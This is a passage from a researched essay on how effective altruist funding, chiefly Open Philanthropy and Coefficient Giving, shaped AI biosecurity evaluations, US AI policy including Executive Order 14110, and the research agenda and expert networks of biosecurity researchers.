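Influence over the choice of question is harder to detect. Reflection commissioned a trial in which 20 people without a science background had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a known dangerous virus. Ten used Reflection's Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, an already downloadable rival. A contractor, Nemesys Insights, devised the marking scheme with outside specialists and left some key steps out of it to avoid creating an information hazard.

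Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi group's total score. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The low scores are consistent with that, but every participant had an AI model, so the trial couldn't measure how much either model helps compared with using the internet alone. The trial was designed to show whether Beam was more dangerous than a model already available, which Reflection needed to know before releasing it.

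Evaluators also depend on developers for access. GPT-5.4 and two recent Claude models refused every attempt at one ABC-Bench task, so Liu and colleagues could not score them on it. Only the developer can provide a version without safeguards. As safeguards improve, outsiders will find it harder to test models without developers' cooperation, even if philanthropists pay for all the testing.

### Which biology gets tested

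The tests that measure ability are weighted towards viruses. One of SecureBio's three question sets is entirely about virology. Another covers human pathogens, but all the examples that Reflection gives are viruses. Reflection's human trial and the longest task that Zhang and colleagues set each concerned a virus. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench cover skills useful for almost any kind of biological work.

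Toxins and agriculture get less attention. BioTIER includes both, along with bacteria, fungi, parasites and prions, which are infectious proteins. But it records only whether a model gives a substantive answer, so it can show a developer that its model will discuss a dangerous crop disease, but not whether the advice is good. Meta's private tests do measure knowledge of bacteria and toxins, so this gap is smaller for developers that commission their own tests.

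Concern about global catastrophes probably explains much of this pattern. A toxin harms only the people exposed to it, whereas a contagious virus can spread around the world from a single release. An organisation that aims to measure global catastrophic risk, as SecureBio openly does, should therefore spend more time on viruses. Someone who thinks a small attack with a toxin is much more likely would want a different set of tests.

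The tests focus on novices because of the idea that lack of skill is the main barrier to an attack. The question sets check fairly directly whether a model has specialist knowledge that an amateur lacks. They show much less about how a model could help state weapons programmes, which can hire virologists and give them laboratories. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, and warns that advanced AI could speed them up. None of the seven tests measures how much a model would help a large team of experts working for years.

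World-Class Biology, a newer test, requires models to interpret research findings and combine ideas from different fields. Biologists with doctorates averaged less than 14% on it, and the best model in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Kimi K3, scored 47.9%. In its 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving encourages evaluators to develop this kind of test.

The focus on chatbots is harder to explain in the same way. Specialised biological design tools, such as programs that propose new proteins, might help a skilled team create something worse than anything in nature, so someone worried mainly about global catastrophes would have good reason to test them. None of the seven tests in the table covers these tools. SecureBio has made a start with ABLE, which measures how well language models can use protein design tools, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND have published a risk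 index for the tools themselves.

The most likely reason is that the companies whose safety frameworks call for biology tests make general-purpose models. Many specialised tools come from university groups, which have no comparable release process and no budget for outside evaluators. Demand from developers therefore seems to have shaped this part of the coverage more than funders' priorities did.

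BioTIER covers the widest range of biological threats of any test in the table, and Coefficient Giving and Sentinel Bio both helped pay for it. This is also evidence that effective altruist money doesn't always narrow the subject. Its main focus is still catastrophe, with 249 of its 542 prompts in the highest-risk category. SecureBio drew up the risk categories with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (another Open Philanthropy grantee), RAND, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and experts at MIT.

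## How did funded experts reach government?

In 2023 governments began to decide which dangers AI developers should test for, and people supported by Open Philanthropy were well placed to advise them. Some held fellowships in Congress and federal agencies, some worked at think tanks that Open Philanthropy funded, and a few took senior government jobs. There is strong evidence that they had access to officials, and some helped draft policy. It is much harder to show that biological risk is part of AI policy because of them.

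### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

Few congressional offices employ anyone with technical training, so outside groups such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the nonprofit TechCongress pay for fellows to work in them. Open Philanthropy (2022) provided $2.87 million for the first class of its own Technology Policy Fellowship. That was about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows, including the cost of running the programme and grants to some of the hosts.

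Ten fellows worked on AI and five on biosecurity. According to the biographies Open Philanthropy published, ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Both congressional fellows worked on AI. Two of the biosecurity fellows joined the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. The other three went to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Open Philanthropy had been funding since 2017. One of those three fellows, Shayna Korol, co-wrote NTI's 2023 paper on catastrophic biological risks.

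The programme soon became a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It relies on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay people who work in government. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Horizon had fellows with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators working most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that the government license developers of advanced AI. Current and former fellows also worked at three federal departments and for two of the committees that handle AI bills.

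These jobs can carry influence. Open Philanthropy's description of the fellowship mentioned drafting legislation and educating members of Congress. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues their funder has an interest in. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Heinrich's office said senior staff supervised its fellow, and Blumenthal's said the senator made his own decisions.

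The 2022 biographies partly support Zwetsloot. Krystal Jackson had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives, a group that later helped hold a congressional briefing on how existing AI systems harm civil rights. Michael Yang had worked on algorithmic fairness. But Politico also found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Such an invitation can attract like-minded people even without screening. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview.

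The fellowships offer only weak evidence about biology. Young's fellow specialised in biosecurity, but the senator's office said the fellow had little to do with AI policy and mostly helped with Young's work on a national commission on biotechnology. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes more relevant work by a fellow at the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, who studied whether export controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology and later received an offer to stay in government.

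Horizon has kept its ties to its first funder, Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from there. But the Washington Examiner reports that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the cost of the first class of fellows. The Examiner counted nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon told the newspaper that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum and that the host organisations decide what fellows work on.

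### CSET and RAND

Open Philanthropy spent far more on think tanks. In January 2019 it gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), Open Philanthropy explained that officials would probably face more decisions about AI and needed good advice. It thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents. It also worried that the new centre might prompt governments to regulate AI too early, which suggests that it did not want strict rules from the start.

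The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) puts Open Philanthropy's support for CSET from 2019 to 2021 at $97 million, which matches the launch grant plus a $42 million increase that CSET announced. The grant records total slightly more, about $102 million. They include the launch grant, $8 million that Open Philanthropy lists for January 2021, and $38.9 million listed in Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* (2021).

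When CSET announced the increase, it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Former employees were working in Congress, the National Security Council and the White House science office. The centre's director said the funding let researchers pursue important topics without short-term deliverables. Open Philanthropy had offered Johns Hopkins similar freedom. A CSET spokesperson told Politico that the centre had complete discretion over its research and recommendations.

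RAND, which had worked with Gryphon on an early uplift comparison, needed Open Philanthropy less than CSET did. It has advised the US government for 75 years and manages four federally funded research centres. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million for AI in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May. Open Philanthropy lists the biosecurity gift at $14 million, perhaps because it added money later. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a further $10.5 million from the AI budget that October, bringing the three gifts to $30 million.

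RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend all three gifts at his discretion. He used the biosecurity gift for research on pandemic preparedness and for training people in the field. According to Open Philanthropy, the first AI gift paid for a technology policy training programme and a research fund to help policymakers. The support has continued on a smaller scale. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) lists $2.5 million in May 2025.

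A RAND spokesperson told Politico that strict guidelines stop funders from influencing its analysis, and that the 2023 gifts did not affect its recommendations. Such rules can protect findings from interference but have little effect on which subjects an institution has the money to study. For example, the director of RAND's biosecurity centre, Sella Nevo, told VentureBeat in December 2023 that it was RAND's youngest centre and one of its smallest, with a handful of researchers and enough funding to grow. Some of that funding came from Open Philanthropy.

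The first fellowship class and the CSET and RAND awards come to about $137 million. Only the $14 million gift and part of the fellowship money, a little over a tenth of the total, were specifically for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy seems to have built its Washington network mainly to improve AI policy as it saw it, which makes it less likely that the network was meant to promote biosecurity. But people who worry about catastrophic misuse of AI were likely to bring up biological weapons anyway.

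### Jason Matheny's career

Matheny had held senior government posts before Open Philanthropy funded his work at CSET. He had worked in global health and then directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which develops technology for US intelligence agencies. He told senators in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that he had also been assistant director of national intelligence. Open Philanthropy checked his reputation with defence and intelligence leaders before making the CSET grant. It valued his standing in government, his attention to the risks of new technology and his interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. It said it would have to reconsider its support if he left CSET.

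Matheny left for the White House in March 2021, but Open Philanthropy still gave CSET the $38.9 million five months later. He held senior technology posts at the National Security Council and the White House science office until June 2022, and then became head of RAND. In September 2023 he also became one of five trustees who help choose Anthropic's board, for a term that was due to end that December. RAND said it had reviewed the role for conflicts of interest and that he had no financial stake in the company. He also served on Horizon's advisory board at some point.

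Matheny brought people he knew with him. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that he used the 1970 law to hire Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on exporting advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. He told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. The case shows how easily people moved from CSET into government, but it concerns chips and isn't evidence about biology.

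Jeff Alstott, another member of this circle, had managed intelligence research that included AI and biosecurity. He worked with Matheny at the White House and followed him to RAND.

Both men had made their contacts in government through public service, not through Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy probably didn't give Matheny his interest in biology either. Matheny (2023) listed the design of advanced biological weapons among the threats from AI for a Senate committee on 8 March, a month before the first RAND gift. That year he also briefed the House intelligence committee on synthetic biology and AI, which RAND called two significant threats. The gifts let people who already held these views hire staff and train successors.

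### Who put biology in the executive order?

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the US government's first broad attempt to oversee advanced AI. The table lists its main provisions on biology. All but the last come from the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), and CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* describes the last.

| Section | Purpose | Biology's place |
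|---|---|---|
| 3(k) | Define the powerful models that the order covers | Help for non-experts with CBRN weapons is the first of three example dangers |
| 4.1(a) | Produce guidance and benchmarks for testing models | Cybersecurity and biosecurity are the two examples |
| 4.1(b) | Have the Energy Department build testing tools | Biological threats are one of six kinds |
| 4.2(a) | Make developers report test results | Biological weapons are the first of four subjects |
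| 4.2(b) | Set the size at which reporting begins | The threshold is lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data |
| 4.4(a) | Study how people could misuse AI to create CBRN threats | Biological weapons are the particular focus, and the National Academies were to study biosecurity risks |
| 4.4(b) | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Entirely biological |

The reporting rules treated biology as a special case. Until official testing guidance was ready, developers had to report their results on biological weapons, but the rule did not mention chemical or nuclear ones. It covered only tests that a company had chosen to run, so it did not require anyone to test for biological risk. The size threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> training operations for most models and 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower, for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

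In a second article, in December 2023, Politico investigated RAND's part in the order. According to a letter on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), it found that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains every provision in the table except the definition in section 3. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. The Washington Examiner reported that Matheny told staff in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week".

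Alstott's public proposals allow a rough comparison. He gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), about six weeks before Biden signed the order. In two of them, he wanted suppliers of synthetic DNA to check who their customers were and whether their orders could be dangerous. The other four would have made owners of large computing clusters report them, imposed security rules on developers, required independent assessments of new models and made it easier to share information about safety problems.

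The testimony closely resembles the order in places. Alstott suggested that security rules could start at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same as the order's general threshold, and both documents covered computing clusters and DNA screening. These similarities fit Politico's account but can't show who influenced whom, since the White House may already have settled on the number when Alstott testified. The order's lower threshold for biological data, one of the clearest signs of special concern about biology, does not appear in the testimony.

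The order fell short of the six recommendations, although Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wrote in the 2024 letter that it captured all of them. Alstott wanted independent assessors to examine models and thought the government could hold back those that failed, but the order's reporting rules relied on developers' own results. He wanted DNA screening to be compulsory, and the order made it a condition of federal research funding. The order set up no licensing system for advanced AI, which Matheny and Alstott had both promoted. In April 2023 Alstott said he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties.

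Some of the biology provisions also had other obvious sources. CSET notes that experts, including the US government's own biosecurity advisory board, had recommended compulsory DNA screening for decades. The health department had published voluntary screening guidelines in 2010. The commitments that AI developers made to the White House in July 2023 already covered tests for biological risk. Casagrande, whose firm tested models for Anthropic, had also been warning officials. Nevo told VentureBeat that RAND's biosecurity centre was not directly involved in the order and had not known about it, though he thought the centre's work might have indirectly influenced parts of it.

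The accounts agree that RAND contributed to the order, but none of them identifies which sentences it wrote. Concluding that philanthropic money put biology in the order requires showing that the biology provisions came from RAND's drafts, that the White House would otherwise have left them out, and that RAND would not have offered them without the gifts. It is quite likely that at least some of the provisions came from RAND's drafts. It is doubtful that the White House would have left out DNA screening, which already had a lot of support, but more plausible that it would have left out the special threshold. The claim that RAND would not have offered the provisions without the gifts is the weakest of the three, given Matheny and Alstott's earlier work.

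Influence is easier to see in testimony to legislators. A witness with good credentials can reach them long before anyone has run a decisive test. Alstott testified that existing models could already help people outside governments carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. He cited no experiment, and two months earlier Anthropic had said its model's advantage over the internet was probably small. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

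### Britain

There is much less evidence from Britain. Politico wrote in 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "now largely dominate" the country's efforts to regulate advanced AI, but it named none of them and did not mention biology. Funded experts had tried to influence British policy by then. Ord, Lewis and Leung had worked on the 2021 report about the country's resilience to extreme risks, and Open Philanthropy later funded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. But people can contribute to a report or run a think tank without working in government. A convincing case about the AI Security Institute would require evidence of which biosecurity specialists it hired, who had supported them and what they changed.

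### Ties to the developers

Critics suspected a financial motive as well as an ideological one. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 as part of a $124 million funding round. Sam Altman of OpenAI had earlier led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, was on OpenAI's board until 2021. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Luke Muehlhauser, who handled Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET and its AI gifts to RAND, was one of Anthropic's four directors in 2023.

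Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench a few large companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that strict rules for the most powerful models would burden exactly those companies and spare smaller ones. He also said that Open Philanthropy had received no shares for its grant to OpenAI and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for licensing, but Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed it.

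Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. This answers the charge of personal greed better than the wider charge of a conflict of interest, because a foundation that holds shares in Anthropic can give away more money if the company does well. Still, it is hard to see how the order's biology rules would have served that interest, since developers only had to report tests they had already run.

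The network's critics also disagree about what it wants. Raji feared that attention to catastrophe would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. In his letter, Cruz accused RAND of helping the Biden administration police misinformation, and treated the order as a way to control speech. He wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of the AI companies; most of its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. He put its 2023 gifts to RAND at $16 million, which covers the two AI gifts but leaves out the one for biosecurity.

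President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his officials have since made effective altruism a political target. Forlini reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) that in September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and a senior Pentagon official called the movement's ideology dangerous. Forlini sees these attacks as a way to discredit broader public worry about AI before it leads to legislation. The attacks have not targeted biosecurity, which the same administration named as a priority for its AI testing centre in 2025.

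## Did the money change what biosecurity researchers study and say?

Put together, the critics' complaints about biosecurity funding describe a loop:

1. A funder chooses a topic, such as engineered pandemics.
2. Its grantees publish on that topic.
3. Governments and AI developers act on the publications.
4. Their interest gives the funder a reason to spend more.

If there is a feedback loop between funding and research, biological risk could become the top priority in AI testing even if the danger didn't warrant it, and without anyone being dishonest.

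Money could affect what the field studies and says in three ways, and which of them apply matters when deciding how much weight to give the experts' agreement. Researchers might change topic to win grants, in which case they would be working on something else without the money. Funders might pick researchers who already agree with them. Those researchers are sincere, but the public hears more from them than from others. Or doubters might keep quiet for fear of losing money, in which case the experts agree less than they seem to.

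### The dispute at Johns Hopkins

Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher who had worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, made the most specific accusation. She told Politico around the end of 2023 that superiors there pushed staff towards work on catastrophic risks to secure grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work long predated the grants and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to study existential risk.

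The centre is right about its history. It was studying very large attacks well before Open Philanthropy existed. In 2005 it ran Atlantic Storm, an exercise in which former senior officials played heads of state during a smallpox attack. Open Philanthropy praised the exercise when it explained its 2017 grant, along with a 2015 study that asked experts how likely a bioterrorist attack was and found that they disagreed considerably.

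The point about existential risk is true only in a narrow sense, because Open Philanthropy did pay for work on global catastrophic risks, which can fall well short of an existential catastrophe. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's announcement, *Open Philanthropy Project Awards $16 Million to Center for Health Security* (2017), mentions preparing for "the most serious global biological risks". Open Philanthropy again listed global catastrophic risks among the purposes of a larger grant in 2019.

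The centre planned to spend a third of its expected budget, about $2.7 million a year, on these risks. Hardly anyone had been doing such work, so this was probably a big change in what the staff did. But even if Open Philanthropy's money paid for all the work on catastrophes, about half the grant remained for ordinary health security.

These records make Connell's account plausible, because once managers have told a funder how they plan to divide their staff's time, someone has to tell the staff about the plan. But the records don't show how hard anyone pushed, or that a researcher changed a conclusion. They also fit with grantees' reply that nobody told them what to study. A funder that publishes its priorities and discusses a list of projects with an organisation's leaders has little need to instruct researchers directly.

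The grant's effect also depends on what the staff would have done without it. Effective altruists make this comparison when they judge a donation. Campos and Schiff explain in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that if other teams would have made the same discovery anyway, paying for one more researcher achieves little. Without the grant, the Johns Hopkins centre would have depended more on government contracts. The grant therefore replaced some of the government's influence with the donor's and probably gave the centre's leaders more choice overall, though their junior colleagues may have seen it differently.

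Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered the critics by noting that people had once derided pandemic work as speculative. COVID-19 made that criticism look foolish, but the pandemic is much weaker evidence about engineered pathogens or AI. Berger's defense of the choice of subject also didn't address Connell's complaint about how researchers came to work on it.

There is reasonably good evidence that money changed the balance of topics at Johns Hopkins. The evidence elsewhere is limited, because Connell is only one named source and no other biosecurity centre has published a comparable before-and-after record of how its staff spend their time.

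### Fear of losing grants

Politico also spoke to researchers who would not give their names because they feared losing funding. Their testimony is hard to weigh because readers can't tell how many people share the fear or whether any of them has been refused a grant, but people who really were afraid would ask for anonymity.

A better-documented case comes from research on existential risk in general. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticised the field for relying on what it called a techno-utopian approach. Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. In a forum post with the same title, Cremer wrote that more than 20 people had reviewed the paper, which went through 28 versions. Some reviewers, often senior scholars, tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. They said privately that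 criticising central figures in effective altruism could cut people off from funding, including Open Philanthropy's. Others privately thanked Cremer and Kemp for writing what they would not have dared to write. Cremer did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

Several grantmakers replied under the post. One promised that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions. Another wrote that whoever had predicted trouble "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". Two more offered to fund critical work. Other commenters thought the paper had annoyed people because it covered too much with too little argument, and one asked whether the threat to funding was real.

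Nobody in the exchange described an actual loss of funding. The replies are good evidence that these funders did not intend to punish critics, but they can do little to ease the fear of punishment. Coefficient Giving says it expects to turn down many proposals, even good ones, so a critic whose application fails may never know whether the criticism played a part, and colleagues have even less information about the decision.

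People in biosecurity also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to money. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a critique from inside the movement, argues that worry about information hazards makes it harder for the community to acquire and check knowledge. Someone who doubts a threat model may stay silent because explaining why could mean discussing sensitive details, and outsiders can't easily tell that caution from fear of a funder.

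So some researchers clearly are afraid, but there is little evidence that anyone has lost a grant for dissenting. No one knows how much criticism has gone unpublished.

### Funding people who already agree

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, told Politico that opponents lack the money to answer. Such a funding gap could change the balance of published papers even if nobody changes their mind. To use invented numbers, suppose 20 of 100 researchers think AI greatly increases biological risk, and the other 80 don't. Each writes one paper a year without a grant and five with a grant. If a funder supports 15 of the worried researchers, that group's output rises from 20 papers a year to 80, and its share of the papers rises from 20% to 50%. An official who reads the literature would conclude that the experts are evenly split.

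Hanson's point is weaker for AI companies, which have plenty of money and good reason to show their products are safe. But their funding creates an obvious conflict of interest, and it is hard to think of a charity that exists to fund research questioning catastrophic biological risk.

The careers of people in this network suggest that funders often chose people who were already worried about biological risks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argued in 2017 for spending more to prevent extinction-level biological risks, while Snyder-Beattie was still at the Future of Humanity Institute. By 2019 Snyder-Beattie was investigating grants for Open Philanthropy, including that year's grant to Johns Hopkins. Jason Matheny had also been warning about biological weapons before Open Philanthropy gave money to RAND.

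Jaime Yassif moved from funder to grantee. According to NTI, the grant that came with Yassif's appointment was for strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, reducing biological threats from "powerful actors" and encouraging international dialogue. In 2023 Yassif and colleagues called COVID-19 a "warning shot" and argued for shaping governments' intentions so that they would not develop biological weapons. A critic could fairly say that a funder's idea reappeared in a grantee's publication. But Yassif did not change topic to get money, since Yassif appears to have cared about the subject in both jobs.

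It is normal for philanthropists to choose people who share their concerns. One commenter on Cremer's post suggested that an animal-rights funder could reasonably prefer applicants who care about animals. Another replied that a funder who keeps checking whether researchers share its starting assumption may end up checking whether they reach its conclusions. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have gone that far in biosecurity, since it funded the Johns Hopkins centre generously even though the centre had different priorities.

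The evidence for selection is stronger than the evidence for either of the other explanations. Selection is also the least damning of the three, because it doesn't require anyone to have said something they didn't believe.

### Grantees who disagree

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn made a much harsher accusation in *Propaganda or Science*, a review of papers on whether freely downloadable AI models could help bioterrorists. 1a3orn wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all the bad papers and was paying for "research" that would give the same result whatever the facts were.

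The funding pattern alone can't prove that the money influenced the research. If Open Philanthropy funds nine-tenths of the research on a subject, it will probably fund about nine-tenths of the bad papers too, even if its money has no effect on quality. A fair test would be to sort all the studies by funder and compare their conclusions, as medical researchers do with drug trials. Nobody appears to have done this for AI and biology.

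Open Philanthropy also funded research arguing that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk, because AI does not remove the most important practical obstacles, and that restricting access is not an effective way to reduce the risk. That is close to the opposite of what 1a3orn says the funder wanted, although one paper can't show how often Open Philanthropy funds such work.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has questioned developers' biology tests while depending heavily on Coefficient Giving. The criticism doesn't seem to have hurt its funding. In 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a $68 million renewal over three years, more than double its support over the previous four. But biology is a small part of Epoch's work. The money is for expanding its benchmarks and data and starting new work on the economics of AI, so Coefficient Giving had plenty of reasons to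 renew whatever it thought of the criticism.

The news site Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, has published a criticism of the close ties between AI safety funders and researchers. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes funders and researchers who work in the same few buildings, hire from the same organisations and sometimes marry each other, and warns that people in such a bubble may mistake groupthink for truth. It also reports a complaint that funders influence which topics researchers study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed a surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, partly to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers".

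These cases show that the funder doesn't pay only for agreement, but they are less reassuring about people in weaker positions. A news site can gain readers by criticising its backer, and Epoch's reputation would attract other donors. A young biosecurity researcher who depends on a single grant has more to lose by criticising the funder.

### Expert networks before and after the grants

Scholars have studied the AI safety community more closely than the biosecurity one. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might find the subject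 through a forum, get career advice from an organisation in the network, and write papers that other members discuss on the same forum.

This resembles the loop, except that people and ideas circulate as well as money. Ahmed and colleagues also argue that the community keeps influencing public debate because its members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. If so, a developer could take on the community's priorities by hiring from it, without acting on any particular publication.

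Some people consider an epistemic community a good thing. NTI commissioned a collection of essays on discouraging the use of biological weapons and said it hoped the collection would help create one. Any specialised field needs people who know each other's work, but it becomes a problem when everyone qualified to check a claim has the same reasons for believing it.

Two recent papers discuss what AI safety researchers have done, or could do, about this. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says that scholars accused the field of ideological homogeneity and of excluding outsiders, and that the field has since broadened to include work on governance and the safety of whole systems. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code that would require researchers to document their methods and share their materials publicly, so that outsiders could challenge a small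 group with a lot of influence over policy. Such a code would be hard to apply to biology, where publishing some methods and materials could help people cause harm.

The most useful evidence about biosecurity predates Open Philanthropy's large grants. In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014), Catherine Jefferson and colleagues described a "dominant narrative" in which biotechnology was making mass-casualty terrorism easier. They argued that it ignored tacit knowledge and the difficulty of turning a pathogen into a weapon. Critics of AI testing now make almost the same argument. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, by Lentzos, Jefferson and Marris, is about knowledge that institutions leave out of a discussion because it would get in the way of their goals. It draws on years of attending biosecurity and synthetic biology meetings, including those of the Biological Weapons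 Convention. Two of the three had been going to biosecurity events for more than a decade.

Open Philanthropy therefore can't have created the story that synthetic biology would let terrorists cause mass casualties, or the habit of overlooking objections to it. Governments, earlier foundations and the 2001 anthrax letters had already helped spread that story. But the new money could keep the story's supporters employed, push the discussion further towards global catastrophe, and have people ready when chatbots arrived.

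Other fields have had similar arguments about a dominant funder. In 2008 The New York Times reported on a memo by Arata Kochi, then head of the World Health Organization's malaria programme, who complained that the Gates Foundation's dominance of malaria research could stifle the diversity of scientists' views. Kochi also thought it was getting hard to find independent reviewers, because so many leading researchers depended on the same money. Biosecurity has a version of that problem, with its overlapping circle of reviewers.

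### Does the loop close?

The evidence gets weaker further round the loop.

| Link | Best evidence | Main weakness | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A funder chooses a topic | Open Philanthropy's grant pages and calls for proposals | It also funded a lot of ordinary health security | Strong |
| Grantees publish on it | The Johns Hopkins plan, NTI's papers, SecureBio's tests | Many grantees already held these views | Strong that they publish, moderate that money was the cause |
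| Governments and developers act on it | Developers report SecureBio scores, and RAND helped draft the 2023 executive order | Anthropic's first biology tests came from a government contractor | Moderate |
| Their interest brings more funding | Biosecurity grants have grown quickly since 2024 | The funder mostly gives other reasons | Weak |

Developers' use of SecureBio's tests is the clearest case of anyone acting on grantees' work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) makes a broader claim, that the AI safety community's way of calculating catastrophic harm shaped the frameworks developers publish. The frameworks do resemble that approach, but a company's lawyers and security staff might have started with the worst cases anyway. Developers also don't always test for the risks that grantees write about. Yassif and colleagues, for example, wrote about state weapons programmes, while most of the prominent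 biology tests cover knowledge that a novice would lack.

The last link holds only if the funder spends more because governments and companies responded to earlier work. In its 2026 update, Coefficient Giving mainly gave other reasons, such as rapid progress in AI and the expected arrival of new donors. It also took its growing totals as a sign that it was finding many good opportunities. It helps create some of those opportunities. It encourages existing grantees to bring it bigger plans, and says part of its job is to help create organisations it wants that don't yet exist. This is a loop of sorts, but a shorter one that doesn't involve governments or developers.

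Campos and Schiff point out that people trying to prevent extreme risks get very little feedback, because the events are rare or have never happened. Environmental campaigners can measure water quality or count species, but nobody can count the pandemics that a grant prevented. AI tests do provide some feedback, and it could have been reassuring. If models had stayed bad at virology, their scores would have shown it. But the scores measure only what a model and its users can do. They can't show how many people want to cause a pandemic, and an assumption about that number was one of those that led funders to biology.

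## Did the funded research overstate the danger?

1a3orn's accusation against Open Philanthropy rested on a handful of papers from 2023. Anyone can check it, because 1a3orn named the papers and other researchers have since run the kind of controlled trials those papers lacked. These trials show that AI models now help people with little training answer hard biology questions, but the largest laboratory trial so far found no clear sign that the models help novices complete laboratory tasks.

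### Following the footnotes

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some AI models may prove too dangerous to release for anyone to download, partly because they could help people make biological weapons. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn started by looking up the paper's sources on biological risk.

1a3orn wanted evidence that models provide information an attacker couldn't easily get from a search engine or a textbook, and that lacking this information is a real obstacle. A model makes an attack easier only if both are true. If 99.9% of the difficulty lies in materials and manufacturing, a model that supplies all the knowledge removes only the other 0.1%.

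Few of the sources helped with either point. Some described AI systems for chemistry. Others were statements by OpenAI and Anthropic, including Anthropic's 2023 account of its first biology tests, which gave conclusions but no data. Another source was an essay by a researcher with a $77,000 grant from Open Philanthropy. It called the risks largely speculative and left open whether chatbots taught the subject any better than search engines.

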